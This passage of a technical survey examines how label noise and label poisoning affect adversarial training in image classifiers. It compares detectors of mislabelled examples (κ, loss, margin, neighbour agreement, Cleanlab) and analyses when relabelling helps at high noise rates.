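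Paleka and Sanyal compare two adversaries. One flips each label with probability η. The other, the poisoner, places the same expected number of mislabelled examples wherever they do most harm. The training procedure then fits every label, and the adversaries want the resulting classifier to be as vulnerable as possible. Write $\mathcal{R}_\rho$ for the share of images that an attack of size ρ can turn into errors, for the least vulnerable classifier that fits all the labels. The theorem states, roughly, that

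$$\mathcal{R}^{\text{uniform}}_{2\rho} \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathcal{R}^{\text{poison}}_{\rho}$$

if the poisoner makes a constant share of images vulnerable and the uniform adversary has a training set larger by about a factor of $\log m$, where $m$ is the size of the poisoner's set.

In the proof, each poisoned example spoils a ball of radius ρ around it. Random errors eventually hit every well-populated ball too, but some balls are hit several times before others are hit once. Hitting each of 1,000 equally likely balls takes about 7,500 random errors on average, whereas a poisoner needs 1,000. With random errors, the attack also has to be twice as large, because an error can land anywhere in its ball and be up to 2ρ from other points in it.

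This shows only that uniform noise is nearly as harmful as poisoning in order of magnitude. On CIFAR-10, doubling the attack radius would raise it from 8/255 to 16/255, which is a large difference in practice. The theorem also assumes that the classifier fits every label, which often doesn't happen in adversarial training.

Some noise patterns do much less harm than uniform noise. Paleka and Sanyal construct a dataset in which half the images belong to a few common groups and the other half to many rare ones. Suppose there are 10 common groups, 10,000 rare ones and 1,000 training examples, 10% of them mislabelled. Uniform noise puts about 50 errors into the common groups, or about five in each. If an attack can move an image from one side of its group to the other, these errors make nearly half of all images vulnerable. If all 100 errors fall into rare groups instead, they affect at most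 100 of those groups, which together contain 0.5% of the images.

### Human labelling errors

People probably make most of their mistakes on unusual images, so human errors should resemble the milder pattern. Paleka and Sanyal tested this with CIFAR-10N and its counterpart for CIFAR-100. Three people labelled every image, and the majority vote was wrong for about 9% of the CIFAR-10 images and 40% of the CIFAR-100 images. They trained each ResNet-34 network until it fitted all the labels, then attacked it with PGD. Uniform noise at the same rate made the networks more vulnerable than human errors did on both datasets. On CIFAR-10, the network trained on human labels was almost as robust as one trained on correct labels.

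The experiment also used a memorisation score, which measures how much the loss on an image rises when it is left out of training. A high score means that the network can learn little about the image from the others. The mislabelled images had higher scores than average, which supports the claim that people err on atypical images.

But people also tend to mislabel images as similar classes, so the experiment does not separate the effect of which images are mislabelled from the effect of which wrong labels they receive. It would help to add one control that assigns random wrong labels to the images people mislabelled, and another that applies the human pattern of class confusions to randomly chosen images.

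Low vulnerability does not guarantee high natural accuracy either. Zhang, Song and colleagues trained the semi-supervised method DivideMix on a noisier version of CIFAR-10N, in which human annotators got 40.21% of the labels wrong. It reached 92.56% accuracy, slightly below the 95.08% it reached under 40% symmetric noise but above the 85.84% under 40% simulated image-dependent noise.

All these experiments used standard training. No published study appears to have tested adversarial training on CIFAR-10N or a similar dataset with human labelling errors, so the claim that symmetric noise harms adversarial training more than asymmetric noise is based entirely on experiments with injected errors.

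### Labels chosen to mislead the network

BadLabel, the noise that gives the paper by Zhang, Song and colleagues its name, is designed to make learning as difficult as possible. The algorithm trains a network on correct labels for 120 epochs and keeps a score for every combination of image and class. After each epoch it lowers the score in proportion to the loss that this class would have as the image's label. For cross-entropy, the update for class $k$ before normalisation is

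$$z_k \leftarrow z_k + \alpha \log p_k(x)$$

An image's lowest score therefore belongs to a class to which the network has consistently given a very low probability. The algorithm selects the images whose lowest scores are smallest and relabels each one with its least likely class. The selected images tend to be clear, typical ones far from any boundary, and their wrong labels form clusters.

With 40% of CIFAR-10 labels changed in this way, standard training reached at most 58.79% accuracy, 21 points less than with 40% symmetric noise. At 20%, 60% and 80% BadLabel noise, the best accuracies were 76.76%, 39.64% and 17.80%. Each is slightly below the share of training labels that are still correct. The network seems to have learned the wrong labels as a general rule and repeated them on similar test images. Zhang, Song and colleagues also found that it fitted the wrong labels before the correct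 ones, the reverse of what happens with ordinary noise.

The proposed remedy, Robust DivideMix, adversarially perturbs the labels rather than the images to help separate correct labels from incorrect ones early in training. Compared with DivideMix, it raised accuracy from 58.44% to 86.70% under 40% BadLabel noise, but lowered it from 94.20% to 86.88% under 40% asymmetric noise.

Zhang, Song and colleagues did not train on adversarial images. The smoothing argument gives little reason to expect adversarial training to help against BadLabel, because the neighbours of a mislabelled image often have wrong labels too.

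### When the adversary changes labels during training

Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks*, use adversarial training in a different sense. In their method, FLORAL, the adversary changes labels and leaves the inputs alone. The method trains a support vector machine (SVM), a classifier whose boundary depends on a subset of the training points, called support vectors. Each training point has a weight λ that expresses its influence on the boundary. Training repeats these steps:

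1. Rank the training points by their current weights.
2. Flip the labels of $k$ points chosen at random from the $B$ with the highest weights.
3. Update the weights with one gradient step on the flipped labels, then project them back into the range that the SVM allows.

The adversary targets influential points because a soft-margin SVM tolerates a few flipped labels far from the boundary, and such outliers are easy to notice. BadLabel succeeds with images far from the boundary because it creates clusters of errors instead of isolated ones.

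One of the experiments of Bal and colleagues includes a PGD-AT network. They used 2,000 points in two dimensions, divided into two classes, and flipped the labels of points relatively far from the boundary before training. The table gives accuracy on clean test labels, without any attack on the inputs, at the best and the last checkpoint. (Bal and colleagues call this "robust accuracy", but it corresponds to natural accuracy here.)

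| Labels flipped | Standard network | PGD-AT network | FLORAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 96.0 / 96.0 | 96.6 / 96.4 | 96.8 / 96.6 |
| 10% | 85.9 / 85.5 | 92.7 / 85.3 | 92.4 / 90.7 |
| 20% | 78.8 / 78.7 | 85.4 / 85.3 | 87.5 / 86.5 |
| 25% | 69.3 / 64.7 | 74.0 / 65.5 | 80.1 / 76.8 |

Bal and colleagues conclude that conventional adversarial training does not defend adequately against deliberately chosen label errors. When labels were flipped, the PGD-AT network's best accuracy was five to seven points higher than the standard network's, but at flip rates of 10% and 25% this lead had almost disappeared by the end of training. Random errors at these rates would leave the correct label in a clear majority everywhere, so the large losses probably come from where the errors were placed. The points lie in only two dimensions, where smoothing has more neighbours to use than it has among real images.

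FLORAL's advantage over simpler methods is smaller on a larger task. On film reviews with 40% of the labels flipped, it reached 86.4% accuracy, compared with 77.9% for the language model RoBERTa. A plain SVM trained on RoBERTa's representations of the reviews reached 85.7%, so the adversarial label flips in FLORAL's training added only 0.7 points.

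## Which signals separate right from wrong labels

A detector of wrong labels scores every training image and flags the most suspicious. The usual score is the loss on the given label, but it works poorly when all the errors in a class go to one other class. In standard training, scores based on whether the network prefers another class to the given one miss far fewer of these errors. The geometry value κ is a score of this kind, and Zhu and colleagues found that it separates right from wrong labels better than the loss in adversarial training. However, their evidence consists of plots, and they did not compare κ with simpler scores that need no attack.

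### How to compute κ

κ counts the PGD steps needed to turn the network's prediction away from the given label. For CIFAR-10, Zhu and colleagues used steps of 0.007, a perturbation limit of 0.031 and at most ten steps. The computation for one image is:

1. Set κ to 0 and start from the image, or from a random point within the limit.
2. If the network's prediction differs from the given label, stop and return κ.
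3. If κ is 10, stop and return 10.
4. Take one PGD step that raises the loss on the given label, add 1 to κ and go back to step 2.

If the decision boundary near an image is flat and the attack starts from the image itself, each step brings the image 0.007 closer to the boundary, measured as the largest change in any pixel.

| Distance to the boundary | κ |
|---|---|
| Image already on the wrong side | 0 |
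| 0.005 | 1 |
| 0.02 | 3 |
| 0.03 | 5 |
| More than 0.031 | 10 |

A κ of 0 means the network already assigns the unchanged image to a class other than its label. Values from 6 to 9 cannot occur in this example because the fifth step would take the image to 0.035, the projection pulls it back to 0.031, and the remaining five steps cannot move it any further.

Zhu and colleagues used a random start, which makes these values possible but rare. If the boundary depends about equally on many pixels, the random shifts cancel out at first, but some pixels start near their limit and soon have no room left to move. After $t$ steps the image has moved towards the boundary by about

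$$s - \frac{s^2}{4\varepsilon}, \qquad s = 0.007\,t$$

until it reaches the limit at the ninth step. A boundary 0.02 away now takes four steps instead of three. For κ to be 7, 8 or 9, the boundary must lie between 0.028 and 0.031 away, which is only a tenth of the allowed range. When Zhu and colleagues computed κ for 2,000 test images, they did find few values from 7 to 9.

κ is closely related to the margin, the difference between the network's score for the given label and its highest score for any other class:

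$$m(x) = z_y(x) - \max_{k\neq y} z_k(x), \qquad d \approx \frac{m(x)}{\|\nabla_x m(x)\|_1}$$

Here $d$ is the distance to a flat boundary, and the denominator adds up how strongly each pixel affects the margin. If two images have the same margin, the one whose margin changes more easily has the lower κ. But κ is 0 for every negative margin, so it does not show whether another class scores slightly or far above the label.

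### κ against the loss

Zhu and colleagues compared κ with the loss on unchanged images in CIFAR-10 experiments with 10% to 40% of the labels wrong, under both symmetric noise and pair flipping. They computed both scores at epochs 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100, and plotted each score's distribution separately for correctly labelled and mislabelled images.

Under symmetric noise, both loss and κ distinguished correctly labelled images from incorrectly labelled ones, though many images in the two groups had the same loss. The scores differed most at 40% pair flipping, where the groups' loss distributions overlapped but κ still separated the groups. Zhu and colleagues conclude that κ is the more stable score across noise rates and types.

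The plots probably exaggerate the difference. To put both scores on the same axis, Zhu and colleagues rescaled each one so that its smallest value became 0 and its largest 1. A single extreme loss then squeezes all the others together. If a network gives every cat 60% for "cat" and 40% for "deer", as in the earlier example of pair flipping, the loss is 0.51 for the correctly labelled cats and 0.92 for those labelled "deer". If the highest loss in the dataset is 10, these values are rescaled to about 0.05 and 0.09. They almost coincide in the plot, even though any threshold between them would separate the two groups perfectly. The mislabelled cats have a κ of 0, while any correctly labelled cat that withstands the whole attack has the maximum of 10, so κ puts them at opposite ends of the axis.

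The loss also has a weakness: unlike ERAT's score, it does not depend on how the network divides the remaining probability. Suppose the network gives an unclear but correctly labelled picture of a horse 35% for "horse" and 13% for each of five other classes. The loss is 1.05, higher than that of the mislabelled cats, so ranking by loss would flag the horse first. The horse's κ is at least 1 because "horse" is still the most probable class.

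For this example, it is enough to check whether the prediction matches the label, without running an attack. Much of κ's advantage under pair flipping may therefore come from whether κ is 0 or higher. Testing whether the number of steps adds information would require comparing κ with the margin on the same networks.

### What a ranking measure would add

The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) would make such a comparison precise. It is the probability that a randomly chosen mislabelled image has a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen correctly labelled one, with ties counted as half:

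$$\text{AUROC} = P(s_{\text{wrong}} > s_{\text{right}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(s_{\text{wrong}} = s_{\text{right}})$$

A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Rescaling the scores does not change the value, because it depends only on their order.

Suppose κ is 0 for 80% of mislabelled images and 15% of correctly labelled ones, and 10 for the rest. The AUROC is then 0.8 × 0.85 + ½ × (0.8 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.85) = 0.825. The AUROC doesn't depend on the noise rate, but precision does. If 40% of 50,000 labels are wrong, 20,500 images have a κ of 0 and 78% of them are mislabelled. At a noise rate of 10%, 10,750 images have a κ of 0 and only 37% of them are mislabelled. A comparison of detectors should therefore report precision and recall as well as AUROC.

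### Ties, cost and timing

In the same example, κ is so coarse that many images tie. At 10% noise, a detector that should flag 5,000 images has to choose them from 10,750 with the same κ, so on average 63% of the images it flags will have correct labels. Ranking these images by loss or margin could break the ties.

The extra computation needed to obtain κ depends on the training objective. Calculating κ separately for a whole dataset takes about as much computation as generating its adversarial examples. PGD-AT already attacks the given label, so it can record κ during training with almost no extra computation. TRADES would need an additional attack, because its own attack doesn't use the label.

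Like any score that compares the label with the prediction, κ is most useful after the network has learned the classes and before it has fitted the wrong labels. A threshold on κ does not transfer between attack settings. On MNIST, Zhu and colleagues used up to 40 steps of 0.01 with a limit of 0.3, so a κ of 5 means the boundary is much closer to the image, relative to the limit, than it is on CIFAR-10.

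### Rare images that look mislabelled

Unusual but correctly labelled images can also have a low κ, so the relabelling algorithm in the first view also requires a high loss. Zhu and colleagues looked at random images with different values of κ and found that those with high values were typical and easy to recognise, while an oddly shaped 8 from MNIST had a κ of 14 out of 40.

A plot of both scores at 20% symmetric noise supports this combination. Most mislabelled images had a high loss, and among the images with a low loss, κ separated typical ones from rare ones. A low κ with a low loss therefore suggests a rare but correctly labelled image.

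The combined rule cannot protect every rare image. If the network assigns another class a higher probability than the given one, the given label has a probability below one half, so the loss is above 0.69. A correctly labelled image that the network misclassifies therefore never has a very low loss. In the example above, the network misclassifies 15% of the correctly labelled images.

George, Nodet and colleagues (2024), in *Mislabeled examples detection viewed as probing machine learning models*, explain why this problem is hard for any detector. When an example has many similar neighbours and nearly all of them share a label, a different label is probably wrong. When it has only a few and their labels differ, the data alone do not show whether a label is wrong or the example is a genuine exception. They describe data augmentation as one remedy, since altered copies should make rare examples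 easier to learn but leave truly ambiguous ones uncertain.

Mistakes of this kind can also change a dataset's class balance. In their experiments, George and colleagues found that removing suspect examples usually made small classes even smaller. CIFAR-10's classes are all the same size, so experiments on it would not reveal this problem.

### Signals from the course of training

A network's predictions during standard training provide several other scores, all of which adversarial training could record as well. With $E$ epochs, and with $t$ marking the values at epoch $t$, three of them are:

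$$\text{average loss} = -\frac{1}{E}\sum_{t}\log p_y^{(t)}, \qquad \text{average margin} = \frac{1}{E}\sum_{t} m^{(t)}$$

$$\text{disagreement rate} = \frac{1}{E}\,\#\{t : \text{the prediction differs from } y\}$$

Averaging makes a score, such as Lee and colleagues' difficulty score, less dependent on a single checkpoint. A fourth score averages the predicted probabilities over all epochs, then takes the margin between the logarithms of the averages.

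*Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* compares these scores in standard training. Each score flags as many images as there are wrong labels, and the benchmark reports the percentage of wrong labels that the score misses. For every wrong label it misses, it flags one correct label, so precision and recall are equal. The CIFAR results below come from a nine-layer network.

| Score | CIFAR-10, pair flipping 20% | CIFAR-10, symmetric 20% | CIFAR-100, pair flipping 20% | CIFAR-100, symmetric 20% | CIFAR-10N, human errors 40% |
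|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss, last epoch | 13.3 | 9.0 | 49.3 | 12.6 | 15.8 |
| Average loss | 15.6 | 7.5 | 47.1 | 9.8 | 17.2 |
| Margin, last epoch | 11.7 | 9.4 | 29.6 | 15.8 | 15.0 |
| Average margin | 8.3 | 7.1 | 22.2 | 9.0 | 13.1 |
| Disagreement rate | 5.6 | 7.6 | 17.7 | 12.5 | 12.8 |
| Margin of average probabilities | 6.1 | 7.2 | 17.7 | 9.5 | 12.6 |

Under symmetric noise, the average loss separates right from wrong labels nearly as well as the best score. On both datasets, however, it misses almost three times as many wrong labels as the disagreement rate does under pair flipping. This supports the view that κ does well under pair flipping largely because it depends on which class the network prefers.

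Averaging the loss over epochs makes it a slightly worse signal for pair flipping on CIFAR-10, probably because the loss has no upper limit and a few very high values can dominate the average. The benchmark also includes the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the prediction and the label, which ranks images in the same order as the loss at any one epoch but has a fixed maximum. Its average missed 10.4% of the pair-flipped labels, compared with 15.6% for the average loss.

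The margin of average probabilities is the safest choice if the noise pattern is unknown, since it is at or near the top in every column. The disagreement rate did better on Food-101N, a set of food photographs with real labelling errors, missing 33.4% of the errors compared with 35.1% for the margin.

The benchmark leaves out disagreement at a single epoch because it produces too many ties. κ also produces ties, because it is 0 for every image the network assigns to a class other than its label. Averaging κ over the epochs would break many of these ties and make the signal depend less on when κ is measured. The averaging would add almost no computation to PGD-AT, but Zhu and colleagues did not test it.

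A second network can learn what the scores of mislabelled images look like, which removes the need to choose a formula. In *Learning from Training Dynamics*, Jia, Li and colleagues (2022) added label errors to CIFAR-100 and recorded the probability that a network assigned to each image's given label at every epoch. They then trained an LSTM, a network for sequences, to predict from this record whether the label was wrong. They applied this detector to other datasets without retraining it and report better results than with the average margin. It would probably need retraining on records from adversarial training, because the network fits wrong labels more slowly there.

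### Agreement with neighbours

A network's last layer before the output describes each image by a list of features, and images with similar features usually show the same class. An image's label is therefore suspect if most of its neighbours, the images with the most similar features, have a different label. This is close to the version of the smoothing argument that defines neighbours by their features.

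Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An Adaptive Data-Cleaning Framework for Noisy-Label Detection*, measure the share of neighbours with a different label:

$$r_i = 1 - \frac{1}{K_i}\,\#\{\text{neighbours } j : y_j = y_i\}, \qquad K_i = \sqrt{N_{y_i}}$$

where $N_{y_i}$ is the number of images with the same label as image $i$. For CIFAR-10 this means about 71 neighbours.

Suppose all the neighbours of a dog example are also dogs, and 40% of their labels are wrong. If the example is labelled correctly, about 40% of its neighbours have a different label under either noise pattern. If it is mislabelled, about 96% do under symmetric noise, but only 60% under pair flipping. With 71 neighbours, chance variation has a standard deviation of about six percentage points, so even the 20-point gap is usually large enough to tell correct labels from wrong ones. With ten neighbours, the standard deviation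 is about 15 points, and the two groups would overlap considerably.

Fang and colleagues combine this share with two other scores. The first is the distance between the predicted probabilities and the given label, averaged over training and standardised within each class. The second is the image's distance from the nearest cluster centre, which they find without using the labels. A statistical model then divides the images into two groups without a preset threshold. The second score does not depend directly on the label, so it is better suited to finding unusual images than wrong labels.

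With all three scores, a ResNet-50 and symmetric noise on CIFAR-10, they obtained these results:

| Wrong labels | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 34.5% | 99.4% |
| 10% | 60.6% | 98.1% |
| 20% | 87.5% | 94.0% |
| 40% | 95.8% | 94.9% |

At 5% noise, the method found nearly all of the 2,500 wrong labels but also flagged about 4,700 correct ones. Fang and colleagues attribute low precision to the overlap between mislabelled images and hard but correctly labelled ones. They did not test pair flipping. They also used networks pre-trained on other images, which should make the neighbours more reliable than those from a network trained only on noisy labels.

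*Combating Noisy Labels through Fostering Self- and Neighbor-Consistency* (Sun, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses neighbours only to accept labels, not to reject them. It counts a label as correct if the network's prediction for the image is close enough to it, or if all the image's nearest neighbours share the label and their predictions are, on average, close enough to it. The second test could save a rare image that the network misclassifies. But with five neighbours and 40% random errors, only 0.6⁵, or about 8%, of correctly labelled images would have neighbours that all share their label.

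Comparing an example's label with those of its neighbours does not catch errors that form clusters, as with BadLabel or a breed of dog that annotators consistently mistake for a cat.

### Agreement between models

Several networks can provide stronger evidence of a wrong label than one. If two networks both predict "dog" for an image labelled "cat", the label is suspect. Disagreement between the networks is not enough, because an image that one classifies as "dog" and the other as "wolf" is probably just difficult. A useful score is therefore the average probability that the networks assign to the label, or the share of networks that predict a different class from the label.

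The closely correlated losses in the experiments by Dong, Xu and colleagues suggest that two networks trained on the same images may make the same mistakes. A second network with a different random seed may therefore add little.

Cross-validation divides the dataset into parts and scores each image with a network that did not train on it and so cannot have memorised its label. But *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* finds that this often makes detection worse. With 20% pair flipping on CIFAR-10, the margin at the last epoch missed 29.1% of the label errors with cross-validation and 11.7% without it. The paper suggests this may be because each network has fewer training images and because scores from different networks may not be comparable.

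Cross-validation did help on the cleaner version of CIFAR-10N, where human annotators mislabelled 9% of the examples. It reduced the share of errors missed from 33.4% to 29.9%. But the margin of average probabilities missed only 23.4% and needs just one network. Training fewer networks matters even more in adversarial training, where five-fold cross-validation would require five long training runs.

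### Does the ranking carry over to other errors?

George and colleagues tested detectors on 19 text and tabular datasets, using linear models and decision trees instead of image networks. They compared uniform noise with errors from imperfect labelling rules, such as keyword rules for classifying text. Detectors that did well on uniform noise did not reliably do well on rule-based errors, and no detector was clearly the best overall.

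Rule-based errors were usually harder to deal with than uniform noise, but the noise rates also differed. George and colleagues created uniform noise by replacing 30% of the labels with random ones. Some of these matched the original labels, so only about 15% were wrong in datasets with two classes. The rules produced a higher error rate in ten of the fifteen two-class datasets.

Their results also show that a better AUROC does not guarantee a better classifier. After suspect examples were removed, the final classifier's loss was only mildly related to how well the detector had ranked them. If two detectors make the same number of mistakes, the one that discards rare, useful examples will do more harm.

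The detectors also worked better on datasets where the underlying model was more accurate. Adversarial training could therefore make detection harder, because it lowers natural accuracy and so makes the network disagree with more correct labels. But adversarially trained networks also often fit wrong labels more slowly, which should make those labels easier to find. We cannot tell from the standard-training benchmarks which effect is larger.

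### Signals tested in adversarial training

Several of these signals already appear in adversarial training methods, though often for purposes other than finding wrong labels.

| Signal | Use in adversarial training | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| κ and the loss | Zhu and colleagues compare them as detectors | Density plots for both noise patterns |
| Squared distance between prediction and label | ERAT selects trustworthy labels with it | Accuracy of the final classifier on unaltered images |
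| Loss, margin, gradient size and entropy together | CAAT uses them to weight its perturbations | Average weights of right and wrong labels, accuracy of the final classifier |
| Disagreement rate on unchanged images | Lee and colleagues use it to soften the labels of hard images | Robust accuracy, with mostly correct labels |

The two benchmarks, and the neighbour methods of Fang and colleagues and of Sun and colleagues, use standard training, so their rankings may not hold for adversarially trained networks.

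A direct comparison would need only two PGD-AT runs on CIFAR-10, one with 40% pair flipping and one with 40% symmetric noise, recording κ, the loss, the margin and the prediction for every image at every epoch. One could then calculate the AUROC and the share of missed errors for each score, both at single epochs and averaged over training. If κ does no better than the margin, the extra information from the attack is not worth collecting. If it does better, the next step would be to give κ graded values for images that the network already classifies against their labels, for example by counting the steps in the opposite direction needed to make the network agree with the label.

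## Do detection and relabelling hold up when many labels are wrong?

Relabelling becomes more worthwhile as the number of wrong labels grows, because there are more errors to correct and fewer correct labels to change by mistake. But detection usually becomes less accurate, because the network that finds the errors also learns from them. In standard training, recent methods that correct labels still work at 60% to 80% symmetric noise, though less well. There is much less evidence for adversarial training. Zhu and colleagues tested detection at noise rates up to 40% and relabelling only at 20%.

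### What a detector with fixed error rates achieves

For illustration, imagine a detector that catches 90% of wrong labels and falsely flags 10% of right ones, whatever the noise rate. On 50,000 images it would give these results:

| Wrong labels in the dataset | Flagged labels that are wrong | Images kept | Kept labels that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 69% | 37,000 | 97% |
| 40% | 86% | 29,000 | 93% |
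| 60% | 93% | 21,000 | 86% |
| 80% | 97% | 13,000 | 69% |

The detector is equally good in every row, yet its precision rises with the noise rate while the labels it keeps get worse.

Now suppose that the detector flags an image only if κ is 0, which means that the network's prediction differs from the given label. Suppose also that the prediction replaces the label of every flagged image, and that it is correct for 80% of the flagged images whose given labels were wrong. Every correct label that the detector flags then becomes wrong.

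| | 20% noise | 40% noise |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels at the start | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Wrong labels the detector misses | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Wrong labels replaced by another wrong one | 1,800 | 3,600 |
| Right labels replaced by a wrong one | 4,000 | 3,000 |
| Wrong labels afterwards | 6,800 | 8,600 |

Write $r$ for the share of wrong labels that the detector catches and $f$ for the share of right labels that it falsely flags. Relabelling reduces the number of errors if the share of correct replacements exceeds

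$$c^{*} = \frac{(1-\eta)\,f}{\eta\,r}$$

The break-even point is 44% at 20% noise and 17% at 40% noise, so relabelling would be safer in the noisier dataset if error rates stayed fixed.

If the detector flags every image with κ = 0, every image ends up with the network's prediction as its label, because relabelling would change nothing where the prediction already agrees with the label. Relabelling then helps exactly when the network's error rate on the training images, measured against their true classes, is lower than the noise rate.

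This condition is hard to meet in adversarial training, which lowers natural accuracy. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, PGD-AT at its best checkpoint misclassified 18.2% of unchanged test images at 20% symmetric noise and 22.8% at 40%. If the error rates on training images are similar, replacing every label that disagrees with the prediction would barely help at 20% noise but would remove almost half the label errors at 40%. At 10% noise it would probably add label errors, because PGD-AT misclassified 13.8% of test images even when all the training labels were right.

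Zhu and colleagues limit the damage by also requiring a high loss, but their threshold selects too few images at higher noise rates. It selects about 25 images per batch, while a batch at 40% noise contains about 51 wrong labels, so even a perfect ranking would leave about half of them uncorrected.

### Why the detector's own error rates change

The break-even calculation is too optimistic if $r$, $f$ and the share of correct replacements worsen with noise. Suppose 40% of 50,000 labels are wrong, and the detector catches 70% of the wrong labels, falsely flags 30% of the right ones and finds the correct replacement half the time. It corrects 7,000 labels and spoils 9,000, so the number of wrong labels rises from 20,000 to 22,000.

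One reason to expect such a decline is that the right label's lead over the wrong ones shrinks as noise rises. In the neighbour test of Fang and colleagues, at 40% symmetric noise, 40% of a dog's neighbours would have a different label from it if its label were right, and 96% if it were wrong. At 80% noise, the figures would be 80% and 91%. Chance alone moves each figure by around five points, so the two groups overlap at 80% noise. Pair flipping at 45% is about as hard, since the figures would be 45% and 55%.

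The network's predictions also become less accurate, so they contradict more right labels, and the network has more wrong labels to memorise. Results for Cleanlab, a widely used software package that compares labels with the predictions of networks that did not train on them, show the effect on CIFAR-10. Fang and colleagues report its precision and recall under symmetric noise in standard training, and the last column follows from them:

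| Wrong labels | Precision | Wrong labels found | Right labels falsely flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 52.9% | 93.7% | 4.4% |
| 10% | 62.5% | 94.0% | 6.3% |
| 20% | 67.3% | 93.1% | 11.3% |
| 40% | 72.4% | 90.3% | 23.0% |

Recall hardly changes, but the share of correct labels that Cleanlab flags increases fivefold. At 40% noise, these rates give a break-even point of 38% for relabelling, more than twice the 17% in the illustration.

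Detectors do not always get worse as the noise increases. With a pre-trained ResNet-50, the three-score detector of Fang and colleagues falsely flagged 9.9% of correct labels at 5% noise but only 2.7% at 40%. Its statistical model can separate the wrong labels as a group more easily when there are more of them, and the pre-training probably helps too. With a Vision Transformer, a different kind of pre-trained network, the detector falsely flagged between 11% and 13% of correct labels at both noise levels.

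*Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* trains its networks only on the noisy data. For the margin of average probabilities on CIFAR-10, the share of correct labels flagged as wrong rose from 1.8% at 20% symmetric noise to 5.7% at 50%, and the share of kept labels that were correct fell from 98.2% to 94.3%. The share of wrong labels missed also fell, from 7.2% to 5.7%, but the benchmark flags a fifth of the dataset at 20% noise and half at 50%. Flagging that many labels at random would miss 80% of the errors at 20% noise and 50% at 50% noise.

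Real errors are harder to find. On Clothing1M, where 38% of the labels are wrong, the same score missed 28.4% of the wrong labels. About 82% of the labels it kept were right, compared with 62% of the full set.

### How wrong replacements feed back into training

Suppose an unusual image of a dog is correctly labelled, but the network gives "cat" a probability of 55% and "dog" 40%. The detector flags the image, and its label is changed to "cat". After some epochs of training on this label, the network may give "cat" a probability of 80%. The new label then has a low loss and a high κ, so a detector that checks it will accept it. The network also becomes more likely to classify other dogs with similar features as cats, and some of those images may be relabelled next.

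Training on "cat" makes the model less likely to predict "dog" again, even if the algorithm reconsiders the original label in every epoch, as Zhu and colleagues' algorithm apparently does.

In the PGD-AT results of Chen and colleagues, the network's error rate on unchanged images starts at 13.8% and rises by about 0.22 points for every additional point of symmetric noise. If such a loop used each network's predictions as the labels for the next, and the errors acted like symmetric noise, a dataset with 40% wrong labels would go to 23%, then 19%, and settle at about 18%. A dataset that started with 10% wrong labels would get worse until it also reached about 18%. This rough estimate is optimistic, because a network's errors follow a pattern, which makes them easier for the next network to learn than random errors.

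### Safeguards against the loop

A warm-up delays relabelling until the network's predictions are good enough to use. In *Robust Self-Training with Closed-loop Label Correction for Learning from Noisy Labels*, Lin, Liu and Zhou (2026) used standard training and began relabelling after 40 of 100 epochs. Like Zhu and colleagues, they started 20 epochs before the first cut in the learning rate.

Conservative thresholds limit how many labels change at once. *Synergistic Network Learning and Label Correction for Noise-robust Image Classification* (2022) sets the share of labels to correct in round $k$ at

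$$C(k) = \frac{\tau}{2k}$$

where τ is the current estimate of the noise rate. After each round, the method subtracts the share of labels it has just changed from τ. Starting at 40%, it would replace 20% of all labels in the first round, 5% in the second and 2.5% in the third. The schedule needs the initial noise rate, however, and it counts every replacement as a successful correction.

A small trusted set provides evidence from outside the loop of detection and relabelling. *Using Trusted Data to Train Deep Networks* (2018) was an early proposal of this kind for severe noise. Its method, GLC, uses the trusted images to estimate the transition matrix. *Efficient Bilevel Optimization for Meta Label Correction in Noisy Label Learning* (Nguyen and Ta, 2026) instead trains a small second network to predict corrected class probabilities from an image's features and its given label. It uses 1,000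 trusted images, 2% of the CIFAR training set.

Trusted labels can also dominate training. Nguyen and Ta tested a simpler version of the method on CIFAR-10, and it scored between 66.8% and 67.8% at every symmetric noise rate from 0% to 80%. Having 49,000 additional correct labels made no difference, so this version evidently learned little from images outside the trusted set. Nguyen and Ta likewise attribute its weakness to overfitting that set.

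Soft labels reduce the effect of each mistake, because a doubtful dog can become 60% cat instead of entirely cat. Lin and colleagues combine them with a warm-up and a trusted set. After the warm-up, their method repeats these steps every five epochs:

1. Train a classifier with two output layers, one on the corrected labels and the other on the original noisy ones.
2. Use the noisy output layer to predict which labels the trusted images would have received under the same noise.
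3. On 80% of the trusted images, train a small network to recover the true label from the image's features and this simulated noisy label.
4. Apply the small network to the noisy dataset and mix its new corrections with all earlier corrections and the original label.
5. Choose the weights of the mixture on the other 20% of the trusted images.

Lin and colleagues prove that the best such mixture has an expected loss no higher than that of any of its components, because giving one component all the weight is itself a permitted mixture. The theorem does not cover errors in estimating the weights, and with 1,000 trusted images, only about 200 are available for estimating them.

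The mixture is still very useful in practice. On CIFAR-100 with 60% symmetric noise and 1,000 trusted images, final accuracy was 43.5% with the mixture and 21.5% when the latest correction replaced the label. With 5,000 trusted images, the figures were 50.7% and 47.1%. Protection against bad corrections therefore mattered more when there was less trusted data for learning good ones.

### Which noise rates the experiments cover

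| Noise | Adversarial training | Standard training |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetric, up to 20% | Plots of κ and loss, one relabelling test at 20% | Precision, recall and share of errors missed |
| Symmetric, 30% to 50% | Plots of κ and loss up to 40% | Precision and recall at 40%, share of errors missed at 50% |
| Symmetric, 60% to 80% | ERAT at 60%, with accuracy on unaltered images only | Accuracy of the final classifier |
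| Asymmetric, up to 40% | Plots of κ and loss for pair flipping, ERAT at 40% | Share of errors missed at 20%, accuracy of the final classifier at 40% |
| Asymmetric, 60% | No result from Zhu and colleagues or ERAT | Accuracy of the final classifier, using trusted labels |

ERAT discards suspect labels instead of correcting them, so its results at 60% noise do not test relabelling. The standard-training results in the table above 50% noise report only the final classifier's accuracy. We can tell from them that the complete methods work, but not how many wrong labels they find or how many correct labels they wrongly change.

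### Results from standard training at high noise rates

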